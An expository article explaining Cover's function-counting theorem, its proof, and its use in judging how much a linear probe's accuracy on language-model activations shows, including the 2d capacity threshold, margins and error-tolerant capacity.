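# Cover's function-counting theorem and the capacity of linear probes

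## What a linear probe is and what its accuracy is taken to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries some property of the input, such as the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request. If the probe classifies well, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes the property. Cover's function-counting theorem, which the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965, gives the number of ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. A linear probe is a flat boundary, so the theorem also gives a measure of how strongly a good fit supports the researchers' conclusion.

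### Activations and probes

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. After each layer, the model has a list of d numbers, called an *activation*, for each token position. In most current models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Probes usually take their activations from this sum, so d is the same at every layer. We can picture an activation as a point in d-dimensional space, and most of what follows is geometry in that space.

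To train a probe, a researcher collects texts and gives each one of two labels, runs the model on every text, and records one activation per text at some chosen layer. A text has many tokens, so she also has to settle where in the text to look. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tried both the activation at the last token and the mean over all tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight. The researcher then looks for a list of d weights, w, and a constant b, the *bias*, such that

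sign(w·x + b)

agrees with the label of each activation x as often as possible. The product w·x multiplies every coordinate of x by its own weight and adds up the results. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. Most researchers find w and b by logistic regression, which turns the total into a probability and penalizes confident mistakes, and they usually add a cost on large weights. The model itself stays frozen throughout.

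The points where w·x + b = 0 form a *hyperplane*, which is a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. A probe classifies an activation only by which side of the hyperplane it falls on. Moving the activation parallel to the hyperplane, however far, doesn't change its classification, so the probe uses only one direction in a space of several thousand dimensions.

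Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a diagnostic and compared them to thermometers that measure many places in a network at once. Probes have since been used in deployed systems. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the Google DeepMind research behind the probes, some of them nonlinear, that now help detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on activations from just before a model begins its answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. Using those predictions to choose a model for each question, they matched the best single model in their pool on a mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

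### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

*Training accuracy* is the share of training examples that the probe classifies correctly. *Held-out accuracy* is the same share for labeled examples that weren't used to fit or tune the probe. Alain and Bengio thought validation accuracy was more meaningful than training accuracy, and they warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, which would make its measurements "entirely meaningless".

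The test set must be kept out of tuning as well as training, and tuning includes choosing which layer to probe. A researcher who tries a probe at each of a model's forty layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer. Tsatsos avoided this by dividing the prompts into eight groups, holding out one group at a time, and choosing the layer using only the other seven.

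Many papers report AUC (or AUROC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distinction between training and held-out examples applies to AUC too.

### Labelings, separability and general position

A *labeling* of N activations is any assignment of each activation to one of two classes, regardless of its original label. The mathematical literature also calls this a dichotomy. Each activation can go in either class, so there are 2^N labelings. Three activations have eight labelings. The 450 prompts in Tsatsos's main data set have 2^450, a number with 136 digits, and the division into safe and unsafe prompts is one of them.

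A labeling is *linearly separable* if some hyperplane has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other class on the other. That is, some weight vector w and bias b make w·x + b positive for every point x in the first class and negative for every point in the second. A linear probe can reach 100% training accuracy exactly when the labeling is linearly separable.

If three points on a sheet of paper form a triangle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side. That covers all eight ways of assigning the points to two classes. If the points lie in a row, no line can separate the middle point from the two outer ones. That rules out two of the eight labelings, because the middle point can belong to either class. The loss is due only to the arrangement of the points, since the number of points and the number of dimensions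 haven't changed.

If the line must also pass through the origin, so that b = 0, fewer labelings are possible. Suppose the three points lie above the origin, one to the left, one straight up and one to the right. A line through the origin can separate the left point or the right point from the other two, or leave all three on one side, but it cannot isolate the middle point. That leaves six labelings, the count that *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives for three points in the plane and lines through the origin.

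The condition called *general position* rules out unlucky arrangements such as the row. For hyperplanes through the origin, N points in d dimensions are in general position if every subset of d or fewer of them is linearly independent, meaning that no point in the subset is a weighted sum of the others. In the plane, this means that no point is at the origin and no two points lie on the same line through the origin. Under this condition, the number of separable labelings depends only on N and d. Without it, the number is smaller, as Häberle and Bölcskei note, and harder to calculate.

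A probe with a bias in d dimensions is equivalent to a probe without one in d + 1 dimensions, so the same theory covers both. If we append a coordinate equal to 1 to every activation and append b to the weights, the dot product of the longer vectors is still w·x + b, but the hyperplane now passes through the origin of a space with d + 1 dimensions. This explains the triangle example. When the line need not pass through the origin, the triangle's corners behave like three points in three dimensions, which are linearly independent exactly when the corners do not lie on one line.

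### Three claims in one inference

Researchers routinely infer from a probe's high accuracy that the model encodes the property linearly. Goel and colleagues call linear decodability the "standard operationalisation" of the claim that a model has encoded a feature. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that the usual routine of training a probe and declaring the factor represented if accuracy is high is too permissive. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, recounts an experiment in which a classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on test data, and concludes that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers. But the 94% is the classifier's accuracy, which does not by itself show that the model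 determines whether a statement is true.

At least three different claims travel under the word "encode".

The weakest claim drawn from a probe's accuracy is that some hyperplane separates the N points in this sample by label. Perfect training accuracy proves this claim, but only for those points.

A stronger claim is that the property is linearly *decodable*, meaning that a linear probe can read it from new examples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) states this claim for a given model, place in the model, property and distribution of inputs. The property is linearly represented there if some linear map predicts it with an average error, over the whole distribution, below a stated tolerance. Held-out accuracy is evidence for this, provided the held-out examples come from that distribution. Whether the claim holds can depend on any of the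 four choices. The survey gives an example in which only the definition of the property changed, using OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. With the same network and boards, linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at telling white pieces from black ones, but 99% at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

The strongest claim is *linear encoding*, meaning that the model represents the property along a direction in its activation space. Authors disagree on what this requires, but a probe's score is not enough to show it on either of the following accounts. For Kutluozen and colleagues, the strong form requires that the property account for most of the variation in the activations, so that its direction is one of the main axes of the representation. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. To show use,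 a researcher has to intervene on the representation and find that the model's output changes to match.

Kutluozen and colleagues show that a linear readout can recover quantities that explain little of the variation in a network's activations. They drew pairs of numbers at random, passed them through a fixed set of random wave functions, and fed the result to a small untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about a hundred hidden units, a linear readout recovered the original pair almost perfectly, as well as it did from a network trained for the purpose. They then ran the linear regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the two numbers. This explained 99% of the variation in a trained network with 1,024 hidden units and a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the untrained one, where the rest was curvature that the readout did not use. The example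 has only two underlying quantities, and its targets are continuous, whereas the probe defined above has two classes. It still shows that a decodable quantity is not necessarily a main axis of the representation.

It is harder to tell whether a model uses the information a probe decodes. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate answers in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect them. The best probe reached an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but its score was almost useless for predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. They interpret this as a gap between what a model encodes and what it does. That may be right, but every chain in the prediction test contained a planted error. If the signal is strong in all of them, it can vary little with the outcome, whether or not later layers use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation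 in Language Models* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. Its probes recovered the carry digits of arithmetic problems on held-out data, and the paper concludes that the carries are linearly decodable, but not that the model uses the decoded direction in its computation.

The claim a person needs depends on their purpose. A company that wants to filter harmful requests only needs decodability on the traffic it receives. Someone who wants to say what a model knows, or how it reaches its answers, needs a stronger claim. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. They accept probes as evidence that information is present in the activations, but not as evidence that the model uses it. However, they use the word "encoded" for the conclusion they accept. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable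 Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) pairs "encode", the strongest-sounding verb, with linear separability, the weakest claim. Because the terms are used so loosely, it is safer to check which claim the evidence for each result supports.

### The usual sizes

N is the number of labeled examples in the probe's training set, and d is the dimension of the activation. Formulas for hyperplanes through the origin use d, which becomes d + 1 for a probe with a bias.

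In practice N runs from a few hundred to a few thousand and d from about 2,000 to about 8,000. Tsatsos had 450 prompts, with 375 or 400 available for training at a time, and used models with d = 3,584, 4,096 and 5,120. Goel and colleagues built a data set of 1,400 arithmetic chains and used models with d between 2,048 and 4,096. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is the most extreme of the three, with 100 prompts and 8,192 dimensions. In all three, the probe has more adjustable weights than training examples, and in the last it has about eighty times as many.

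Suppose a probe of this size classifies all its training examples correctly. We then shuffle the labels, so that "safe" and "unsafe" are assigned to prompts at random, and fit a new probe to the same activations. If the new probe also classifies every example correctly, and this keeps happening with further shuffles, then the original fit was no evidence that the activations carry the property. We therefore need to know how many of the 2^N possible labelings of these activations the probe could fit perfectly.

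## The counting theorem and its proof

Suppose that N activations lie in general position in d dimensions. The number of labelings that a probe without a bias can fit perfectly is then

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N − 1 choose 0) + (N − 1 choose 1) + … + (N − 1 choose d − 1)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, and is 0 if k is larger than n. For a probe with a bias, the number is C(N, d + 1).

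If N ≤ d, the sum includes every k from 0 to N − 1. These terms add up to the number of subsets of N − 1 things, which is 2^(N − 1). Doubling gives 2^N, the number of possible labelings, so the probe can fit every labeling.

If N is larger than d, the sum leaves out some of the binomial coefficients, so the probe cannot fit every labeling. When d is small, the fraction it can fit quickly approaches zero as N grows. For d = 3, the formula simplifies to N² − N + 2, so with 100 points the probe can fit 9,902 of about 10^30 labelings.

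The table gives C(N, d) for small N and d, next to the total number of labelings.

| N | 2^N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 62 |
| 7 | 128 | 2 | 14 | 44 | 84 | 114 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 198 |

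For d ≥ 2, every entry below the first row is the sum of the entry directly above it and that entry's left-hand neighbor. For example, the 22 for five points in three dimensions is 14 + 8. Once we have proved this rule, the formula follows by arithmetic.

### The proof

In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, Cover (1964) proved the rule by adding one point at a time.

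Suppose that C(N, d) labelings of N points are separable, and that we add a new point x, keeping all N + 1 points in general position. Every separable labeling of the larger set consists of a separable labeling of the old points plus a label for x. So we can check, for each old separable labeling, whether x can take either label or only one.

The new point x can take either label exactly when some hyperplane that separates the old points passes through x. Each direction needs its own proof.

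First, suppose that w separates the old points and that w·x = 0. Replace w by w + εx, where ε is positive. The value at x is now ε times the squared length of x, which is positive. The values at the old points may also change, but none of them was zero, so none changes sign if ε is small enough. The new weight vector therefore keeps all the old labels and puts x in the positive class. Subtracting εx instead puts x in the negative class.

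Conversely, suppose that x can take either label. Then two weight vectors u and v agree on all the old points but disagree on x. Say u·x = a and v·x = −b, where a and b are both positive. Now consider w = bu + av. At x it gives ba − ab = 0. At each old point, u and v give values of the same sign, so w gives that sign too. Hence w separates the old points, and its hyperplane passes through x. (Cover gets this half from continuity. We can move gradually from u to v without ever misclassifying an old point, and somewhere on the way the value at x must cross zero.)

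If no such hyperplane passes through x, then x lies on the same side of every hyperplane that separates the old points, so x can take only one label.

We still have to count the old labelings for which x can take either label. If w·x = 0, then w lies in the (d − 1)-dimensional space perpendicular to x, so the part of an old point that runs along x adds nothing to its dot product with w. We can therefore replace each old point with its projection onto that space without changing its label. The labelings we want are those that a hyperplane through the origin can produce on these N projected points in d − 1 dimensions.

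If the shadows are in general position, there are C(N, d − 1) of these labelings. Orhan (2014) proves the theorem in much the same way in a short note, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, and justifies this step by pointing out that the hyperplane has lost one degree of freedom. That is right, but it assumes that the shadows are in general position. To prove that they are, suppose d − 1 or fewer of the shadows were linearly dependent. Then some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, would be zero, and the same weighted sum of the original points would be a multiple of x. Those points and x, at most d points in all, would therefore be linearly dependent, which general position rules out.

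Each of the C(N, d) old labelings thus extends in at least one way, and C(N, d − 1) of them extend in a second way:

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

We also need starting values. A single point can take either label in any space with at least one dimension, so C(1, d) = 2. In a space with no dimensions, the only weight vector is zero, which separates nothing, so C(N, 0) = 0. We can also set C(N, d) = 0 for negative d.

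Applying the rule repeatedly, as Orhan does, gives

C(N, d) = C(N − 1, d) + C(N − 1, d − 1)

= C(N − 2, d) + 2C(N − 2, d − 1) + C(N − 2, d − 2)

= C(N − 3, d) + 3C(N − 3, d − 1) + 3C(N − 3, d − 2) + C(N − 3, d − 3),

and so on. The coefficients 1, 1, then 1, 2, 1, then 1, 3, 3, 1 are the rows of Pascal's triangle. After N − 1 steps only one point is left, and the coefficient of C(1, d − k) is (N − 1 choose k). Since C(1, d − k) is 2 for k up to d − 1 and 0 after that, we are left with twice the sum of the first d coefficients. This is the formula.

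### Four points in a plane

We first consider lines through the origin, using the same three points above the origin as before, now called A, B and C from left to right. Of their six separable labelings, two put all three points in one class and four separate A or C from the other two.

We add a fourth point D to the right of C, still above the origin. The line through the origin and D has A, B and C all on the same side. So D can take either label only if A, B and C all have the same label, which happens in two of their six separable labelings. In the other four, D must have the same label as C. That makes 2 × 2 + 4 = 8 separable labelings out of 16, as in the table.

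Suppose we move D along its line to the opposite side of the origin. Any line that had D on its positive side now has D on its negative side, so D's label flips in each of the eight labelings. There are still eight separable labelings, but the list has changed. We can no longer separate A and B from C and D, but we can now separate A and D from B and C, which was impossible before.

If the line can go anywhere, the count for four points is C(4, 3) = 14. Suppose the points are the corners of a square, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and we add (1, 0) last. The other three form a triangle, so all eight of their labelings are separable. A line through (1, 0) can produce six of these, all but the two that separate the opposite corner, (0, 1), from (0, 0) and (1, 1). If a line through (1, 0) did separate them, the center of the square would be on the same side as (0, 0) and (1, 1), because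 it is halfway between them. But it would also be on the same side as (0, 1), because it is halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is on the line.

In that case (1, 0) has to be in the same class as (0, 0) and (1, 1). So no line can produce the labeling that puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) in one class and (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the other. If we read the coordinates as two yes-or-no inputs, this labeling is the *exclusive-or* pattern, which is true when exactly one input is 1. Swapping the classes gives its complement, which is not separable either. The other 14 labelings are separable.

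The missing labelings again depend on how the points are arranged. If the fourth point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, a line can no longer separate it from them, but it can now split the four points into any two pairs. The count is still 14. More generally, when a probe without a bias has N = d + 1 points, the sum in the formula lacks only the last binomial term, which is 1. The formula doubles the sum, so exactly two labelings are missing, and they are complements of each other.

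The proof never used the locations of the points, only the fact that they were in general position. Suppose that one set of activations falls into two tight clusters, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, while another set is scattered at random. If the two sets have the same N and d, and both are in general position, then exactly the same number of labelings is separable in each. The clusters affect which labelings are on the list and how wide a gap the hyperplane can leave between the classes, but they don't affect the length of the list. (The eight corners of a cube, which are not in general position, allow only 104 separable labelings, according to the encyclopedia article *Linear separability*, against the C(8, 4) = 128 of the theorem.)

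### Regions of weight space

So far, each activation has been a point and the weight vector has defined a hyperplane. We can also swap these roles and treat each weight vector w as a point in the d-dimensional space of weight vectors. Each activation x then defines a hyperplane in that space, the set of w for which w·x = 0. Probes on one side of it classify x as positive, and those on the other side classify it as negative.

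N activations give N hyperplanes through the origin, which cut weight space into regions. Two probes classify all N activations the same way exactly when they lie in the same region, so there is one region for each separable labeling, C(N, d) in all. For example, four activations in a plane give four lines through the origin, which cut the plane of weight vectors into eight wedges. Training a probe to 100% training accuracy means finding a point in the region for the correct labeling, which exists only if that labeling is separable.

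This picture gives a quicker proof of the rule. A new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the N old hyperplanes cut it into C(N, d − 1) pieces. Each piece divides one old region in two, so adding the hyperplane increases the number of regions by C(N, d − 1).

Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, counted the walls of these regions as well. A probe that crosses a wall changes its classification of exactly one activation. The number of walls around a region is therefore the number of training labels that we could flip one at a time, with all the others unchanged, and still fit perfectly. Each of the N hyperplanes consists of C(N − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece is a wall of two regions, so the average number of walls per region is

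2N × C(N − 1, d − 1) / C(N, d).

When the number of activations N is at most d, the average is N, so the probe can still fit the labels if we flip any single one. As N grows with d fixed, the average approaches 2(d − 1).

Cover's 1964 report also describes the count in terms of the probe's outputs. The N values that a probe produces, one for each activation, are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. As w varies, these points fill a d-dimensional subspace. The signs of the coordinates divide the N-dimensional space into 2^N orthants, which are the quadrants if N = 2 and the octants if N = 3. Each orthant corresponds to a labeling, and the subspace passes through C(N, d) of them. For instance, a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space passes through at most six of the eight octants.

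### Earlier discoveries of the count

Others found this number before Cover. Cover and Efron credit the cases of two and three dimensions to Jakob Steiner, in 1826, and the general case to Ludwig Schläfli, later in the 19th century. Both were counting regions of space rather than studying classification.

In 1962 J. G. Wendel used Schläfli's argument to show that N points scattered at random on a sphere in d dimensions all lie in a single hemisphere with probability C(N, d)/2^N. For four points on an ordinary sphere, this probability is 14/16, or 7/8.

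To see why, we can pick each random point in two stages, first choosing a random line through the center of the sphere and then tossing a coin to decide which of its two ends to use. Once the lines are fixed, the 2^N outcomes of the coin tosses are equally likely. The chosen ends all lie in one hemisphere if some vector w has a positive dot product with every one of them. We mark one end of each line as a reference point and label it positive if the coin selected it and negative otherwise. The vector w exists exactly when this labeling is separable, which is true of C(N, d) of the 2^N labelings.

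The same fraction is the probability that a random labeling of N fixed points is separable. The positions of the points don't have to be random, so Cover called the underlying problem "combinatorial rather than probabilistic".

By this time engineers were building threshold units, devices that add up weighted inputs and give one of two outputs depending on the total. A linear probe does the same calculation in software. In his report, Cover names several people who had already applied the count to such devices, including R. O. Winder, S. H. Cameron and R. D. Joseph, and says they all used a variant of Schläfli's proof. He sketched that proof too, then added the one that works directly with labeled points. The journal version, *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, followed in 1965 and is the paper people usually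 cite for the theorem.

Discussions of cluster analysis, the statistical practice of sorting individuals into groups, prompted another version. Harding, in *The Number of Partitions of a Set of N Points*, submitted in 1966, counted the ways in which a hyperplane anywhere in space can split N points into two groups. Harding counted a split and the same split with the sides swapped as one, so the numbers are half of Cover's. For example, four points in a plane give 7 instead of 14. Watson, in *On Partitions of N Points*, submitted in 1968, derived Harding's result from Schläfli's by exchanging the roles of points and hyperplanes, much as we did above.

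### Curved boundaries

The theorem also covers many boundaries that aren't flat. Choose d functions φ₁, …, φ_d, which Cover calls measurements, and classify a point x by the sign of

w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x).

The measurements can be nonlinear functions of the point, so the boundary can be curved. But the boundary is still defined by a weighted sum of the measurements, so if we replace each point by its list of d measurements, the boundary becomes a hyperplane through the origin and the same proof applies. As long as these lists are in general position, the number of separable labelings is C(N, d), where d is now the number of measurements and therefore the number of weights.

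Suppose we have five points in a plane. A straight line has three weights, one for each of the measurements 1, x₁ and x₂, and can separate 22 of the 32 labelings. If we add the measurement x₁² + x₂², the boundary can be a circle, which has four weights and can separate 30. If we instead add x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² as separate measurements, the boundary can be any ellipse, parabola or hyperbola. It then has six weights and can separate all 32. The points lie in two dimensions in every case. Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that for polynomial boundaries in general, the result does not depend on the dimension of the original space.

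The definition of general position depends on the type of boundary. For circles, it means that no four of the points lie on a common circle or line. The corners of a square are not in general position for circles, since one circle passes through all four, and no circle can separate the exclusive-or pattern on them. Mehlig shows that thresholding (x₂ − x₁)² at one half does separate it, because this quantity is 1 at the two corners where the inputs differ and 0 at the two where they agree.

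Cover extended the count to boundaries that must pass through k given points. Under a similar condition on position, each of these points reduces the number of free weights by one, so C(N, d − k) labelings remain. The proof used the case k = 1, where the hyperplane had to pass through x.

Curved boundaries can have millions of weights. A polynomial of degree r in m coordinates has (m + r choose r) coefficients. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe with a bias has 4,097 weights, while a quadratic probe has 8,394,753. The quadratic probe could therefore fit every labeling of eight million activations if they were in general position for quadratic boundaries.

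The extension doesn't cover a probe that is a small neural network with trainable layers, because the weights of its early layers affect the output through a nonlinear function. Cover's report listed the capacity of networks of threshold devices as a subject for later work.

The extension does apply to a linear classifier on top of a network that stays fixed. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) uses it for a type of convolutional network that extracts features from signals such as images and sound. It also applies to a probe on a frozen language model, which is a fixed function that turns a text into d numbers. If we replaced the model with an untrained network that also produces d numbers, a probe could still fit exactly C(N, d) labelings of the same N texts, or C(N, d + 1) with a bias, provided both sets of activations were in general position.

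## Why the threshold lies at two examples per dimension

If we label N activations by tossing a fair coin for each, a probe can fit the result perfectly with probability C(N, d)/2^N. The 2 at the front of the formula for C(N, d) cancels one of the factors of 2 in the denominator, which leaves

C(N, d)/2^N = [(N − 1 choose 0) + (N − 1 choose 1) + … + (N − 1 choose d − 1)] / 2^(N − 1).

### Half a dimension per point

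If we toss a fair coin N − 1 times, there are 2^(N − 1) equally likely outcomes, and (N − 1 choose k) of them contain exactly k heads. So the fraction above is the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses. (These are not the tosses that produced the labels, only a way of reading the formula.)

If N ≤ d, there are too few tosses for d heads, so the probability is 1. If N = 2d, the number of tosses, 2d − 1, is odd, so heads and tails cannot tie, and "at most d − 1 heads" means that tails outnumber heads. By symmetry, this has probability one half. The table of C(N, d) shows the same fraction: 8 of 16 labelings are separable for four points in two dimensions, 32 of 64 for six points in three, and 128 of 256 for eight points in four.

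The recursion explains where the coin comes from. If p(N, d) stands for C(N, d)/2^N, dividing the recursion by 2^(N + 1) gives

p(N + 1, d) = ½ p(N, d) + ½ p(N, d − 1).

We can choose between the two terms on the right by tossing a fair coin. Each toss removes one point, and heads also removes one dimension. After N − 1 tosses one point is left, and a probe can fit its label if at least one dimension is also left, which means at most d − 1 of the tosses were heads. Each toss removes half a dimension on average, so d dimensions run out after about 2d points.

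Cover described the threshold as a waiting time. If activations arrive one at a time, each with a random label, the number that arrive before one makes the labeling inseparable has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get d heads. This is because the probability that the first N activations are separable equals the probability that N − 1 tosses contain at most d − 1 heads, which is the same as the d-th head coming on toss N or later. A head takes two tosses on average, so the mean is 2d. The standard deviation is √(2d).

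We can check the threshold directly in one dimension. Each activation is a single number, and a probe without a bias has one weight, whose sign alone determines its predictions. The first activation and its label determine that sign. Each later label has an even chance of matching the probe's prediction, so the probe fits two activations on average before it fails.

J. Koford had already conjectured the mean of 2d, and experiments by Koford and R. Brown had suggested the same value. Cover proposed 2d, or two random patterns per adjustable weight, as the natural definition of *separating capacity*. This also holds for the curved boundaries in the previous section, because the count depends on the number of weights.

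### How sharp the threshold is

The number of heads in N − 1 tosses has mean (N − 1)/2 and standard deviation √(N − 1)/2, and for large N it is close to normally distributed. This gives

C(N, d)/2^N ≈ Φ((2d − N)/√(N − 1)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Orhan derives the same approximation with N under the root instead of N − 1, which makes no practical difference.

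For a probe without a bias and d = 4,096, a common size for a language model's activations, the probabilities are as follows.

| Activations N | Probability that a random labeling is separable |
|---|---|
| up to 4,096 | 1 |
| 7,500 | 1, less about 10^−15 |
| 8,010 | 97.9% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,374 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | less than 10^−70 |

A bias moves the 50% point from 8,192 to 8,194.

For d = 4,096, almost all of the change happens within about 360 activations, or roughly 4% of 8,192. In general, the probability falls from about 98% to about 2% as N goes from 2d − 2√(2d) to 2d + 2√(2d). This range is 4√(2d) wide, so it grows only as the square root of d. For d = 32, the probability falls between about 50 and 82 points, a wide range relative to the capacity of 64. Going from 32 dimensions to 4,096 makes the capacity 128 times as large but the range only about 11 times as wide.

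In high dimensions, the curve is nearly a step at 2d examples. Cover stated that as d grows, the probability of linear separability tends to 1 if the number of examples is any fixed percentage below 2d, and to 0 if it is any fixed percentage above.

The same step appears in logistic regression. If a hyperplane separates the labels, scaling up its weights always makes the correct labels more probable, so no finite weights are best. The maximum likelihood estimate, which unpenalized logistic regression is used to find, therefore doesn't exist. Candès and Sur (2018) restate Cover's result in these terms in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. With random, evenly split labels, the estimate almost never exists if d/N is above one half and almost always does if d/N is below it. They also prove that, for normally distributed data, the transition in d/N has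 a width of order 1/√N, which agrees with the coin tosses.

### d, the VC dimension and 2d

Two smaller numbers are easy to confuse with the capacity. One is d, the largest number of activations in general position for which a probe without a bias can fit every labeling. The other is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, the largest number of points that can be placed so that a classifier can fit every labeling of them.

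For a probe without a bias, the VC dimension is also d. Any d + 1 points have a labeling that the probe cannot produce. Because d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are always linearly dependent, there are weights aᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of the aᵢxᵢ is zero. One impossible labeling gives each point the sign of its aᵢ (points with aᵢ = 0 can have either label). If some w produced it, every term aᵢ(w·xᵢ) with aᵢ ≠ 0 would be positive, and so would the sum of the terms. But that sum is the dot product of w with the zero vector, which is zero. With a bias, the same argument in one more dimension gives d + 1.

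A probe with a bias on 4,096-dimensional activations thus has a VC dimension of 4,097 and a capacity of 8,194. Above the VC dimension, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but its probability barely drops at first. With 4,098 activations in general position, the probe can fit all but two of the 2^4098 possible labelings. Someone who takes a perfect fit as evidence because they have slightly more training examples than the VC dimension underestimates the number of examples needed by nearly a factor of two.

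*Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks* (Kowalczyk, 1993) extends Cover's count to networks with several layers of threshold units. Their maximal capacity in Cover's sense is still two patterns per weight, as for a single unit. The VC dimension of a large enough network exceeds its capacity, which is possible because the VC dimension depends only on the most favorable placement of the points.

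If the researcher fits the probe by least squares, treating the labels as the numbers +1 and −1, there is another threshold at N = d. The squared error is zero only if w·x equals the label exactly for every activation, not just in sign. This gives N equations in d unknowns, which for random labels have a solution only up to N = d. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) gives both thresholds, N = d for zero squared error and N = 2d for linear separation. Between d and 2d, a separating hyperplane almost always exists, but least squares may not find it.

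### Requiring a margin

So far the hyperplane could pass as close to the activations as it liked. If we also require a *margin*, a minimum distance κ between the hyperplane and every activation, the capacity falls. In the 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated by how much. For points in random positions with random labels, the largest number of points per dimension is

α(κ) = 1 / [(1/√(2π)) ∫ (z + κ)² e^(−z²/2) dz], with z running from −κ to infinity.

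The quantity in square brackets equals (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. It is ½ at κ = 0, so α(0) = 2, which is Cover's threshold. At κ = 1 the quantity is about 1.92, so the capacity is about 0.52 points per dimension.

These values are hard to interpret without the units of κ. Shcherbina and Tirozzi's *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* proves the formula that Gardner had derived with a nonrigorous method from statistical physics. In that paper, every coordinate of every point is +1 or −1 at random, so each point lies √d from the origin. If the weight vector is rescaled to length 1, κ is an ordinary distance, and a point's root-mean-square distance from a randomly oriented hyperplane is 1. So κ = 1 requires every point to be on the correct side of the separating hyperplane and at least a distance of 1 from it. For d = 4,096, the points lie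 64 from the origin, so a margin of 1 is 1/64 of that distance.

The proof technique in Stojnic (2013), *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors*, gives a helpful way to read the formula. For a randomly chosen hyperplane, each point has a signed distance, which is positive if the point is on the correct side and negative if not. These signed distances are roughly standard normal. A point's shortfall is the amount by which its signed distance falls below κ, or zero if the point already has the required margin. The quantity in square brackets is the average squared shortfall, and the capacity is the number of points at which the squared shortfalls add up to d.

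With κ = 0, only the points on the wrong side have a shortfall. Squared distances average 1 over all N points, so they sum to N. The wrong half contributes N/2, which reaches d when N = 2d. This gives the same factor of two as the coin-toss argument, using distances instead.

For d = 4,096, the capacity falls from 8,192 points without a margin to about 7,000 at κ = 0.1, 3,900 at κ = 0.5, 2,100 at κ = 1 and 820 at κ = 2. Separation with a wide margin is therefore harder to get by chance than separation without one, but only if N is large enough. With a few hundred points in thousands of dimensions, even random labels can be separated with a wide margin.

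Cover's count holds for any points in general position, but Gardner's formula requires randomly placed points. If the points instead form two tight clusters that are far apart, the margin is much larger for the labeling that matches the clusters than for most others. Rescaling the activations also changes every distance, including the margin. Comparing a probe's margin with Gardner's values therefore requires at least putting the activations on the same scale, and the comparison would still be rough.

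### Allowing errors

Many probes misclassify some of their own training data. To judge a probe that classifies 95% of its training examples correctly, we need to know how many randomly labeled points a hyperplane can classify with at most 5% errors.

Venkatesh and Psaltis (1992), in *On Reliable Computation with Formal Neurons*, studied this question for single threshold units and found that the number still grows in proportion to the dimension. Gardner and Bernard Derrida predicted the constant of proportionality. For an allowed error rate f and no margin, find the x that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability f. The predicted number of points per dimension is then

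1 / [(1/√(2π)) ∫ z² e^(−z²/2) dz], with z running from 0 to x.

The hyperplane misclassifies the fraction f of points with the largest shortfalls, and only the other points count toward the total of d. Stojnic proved that the prediction is an upper bound, so the true capacity may be lower.

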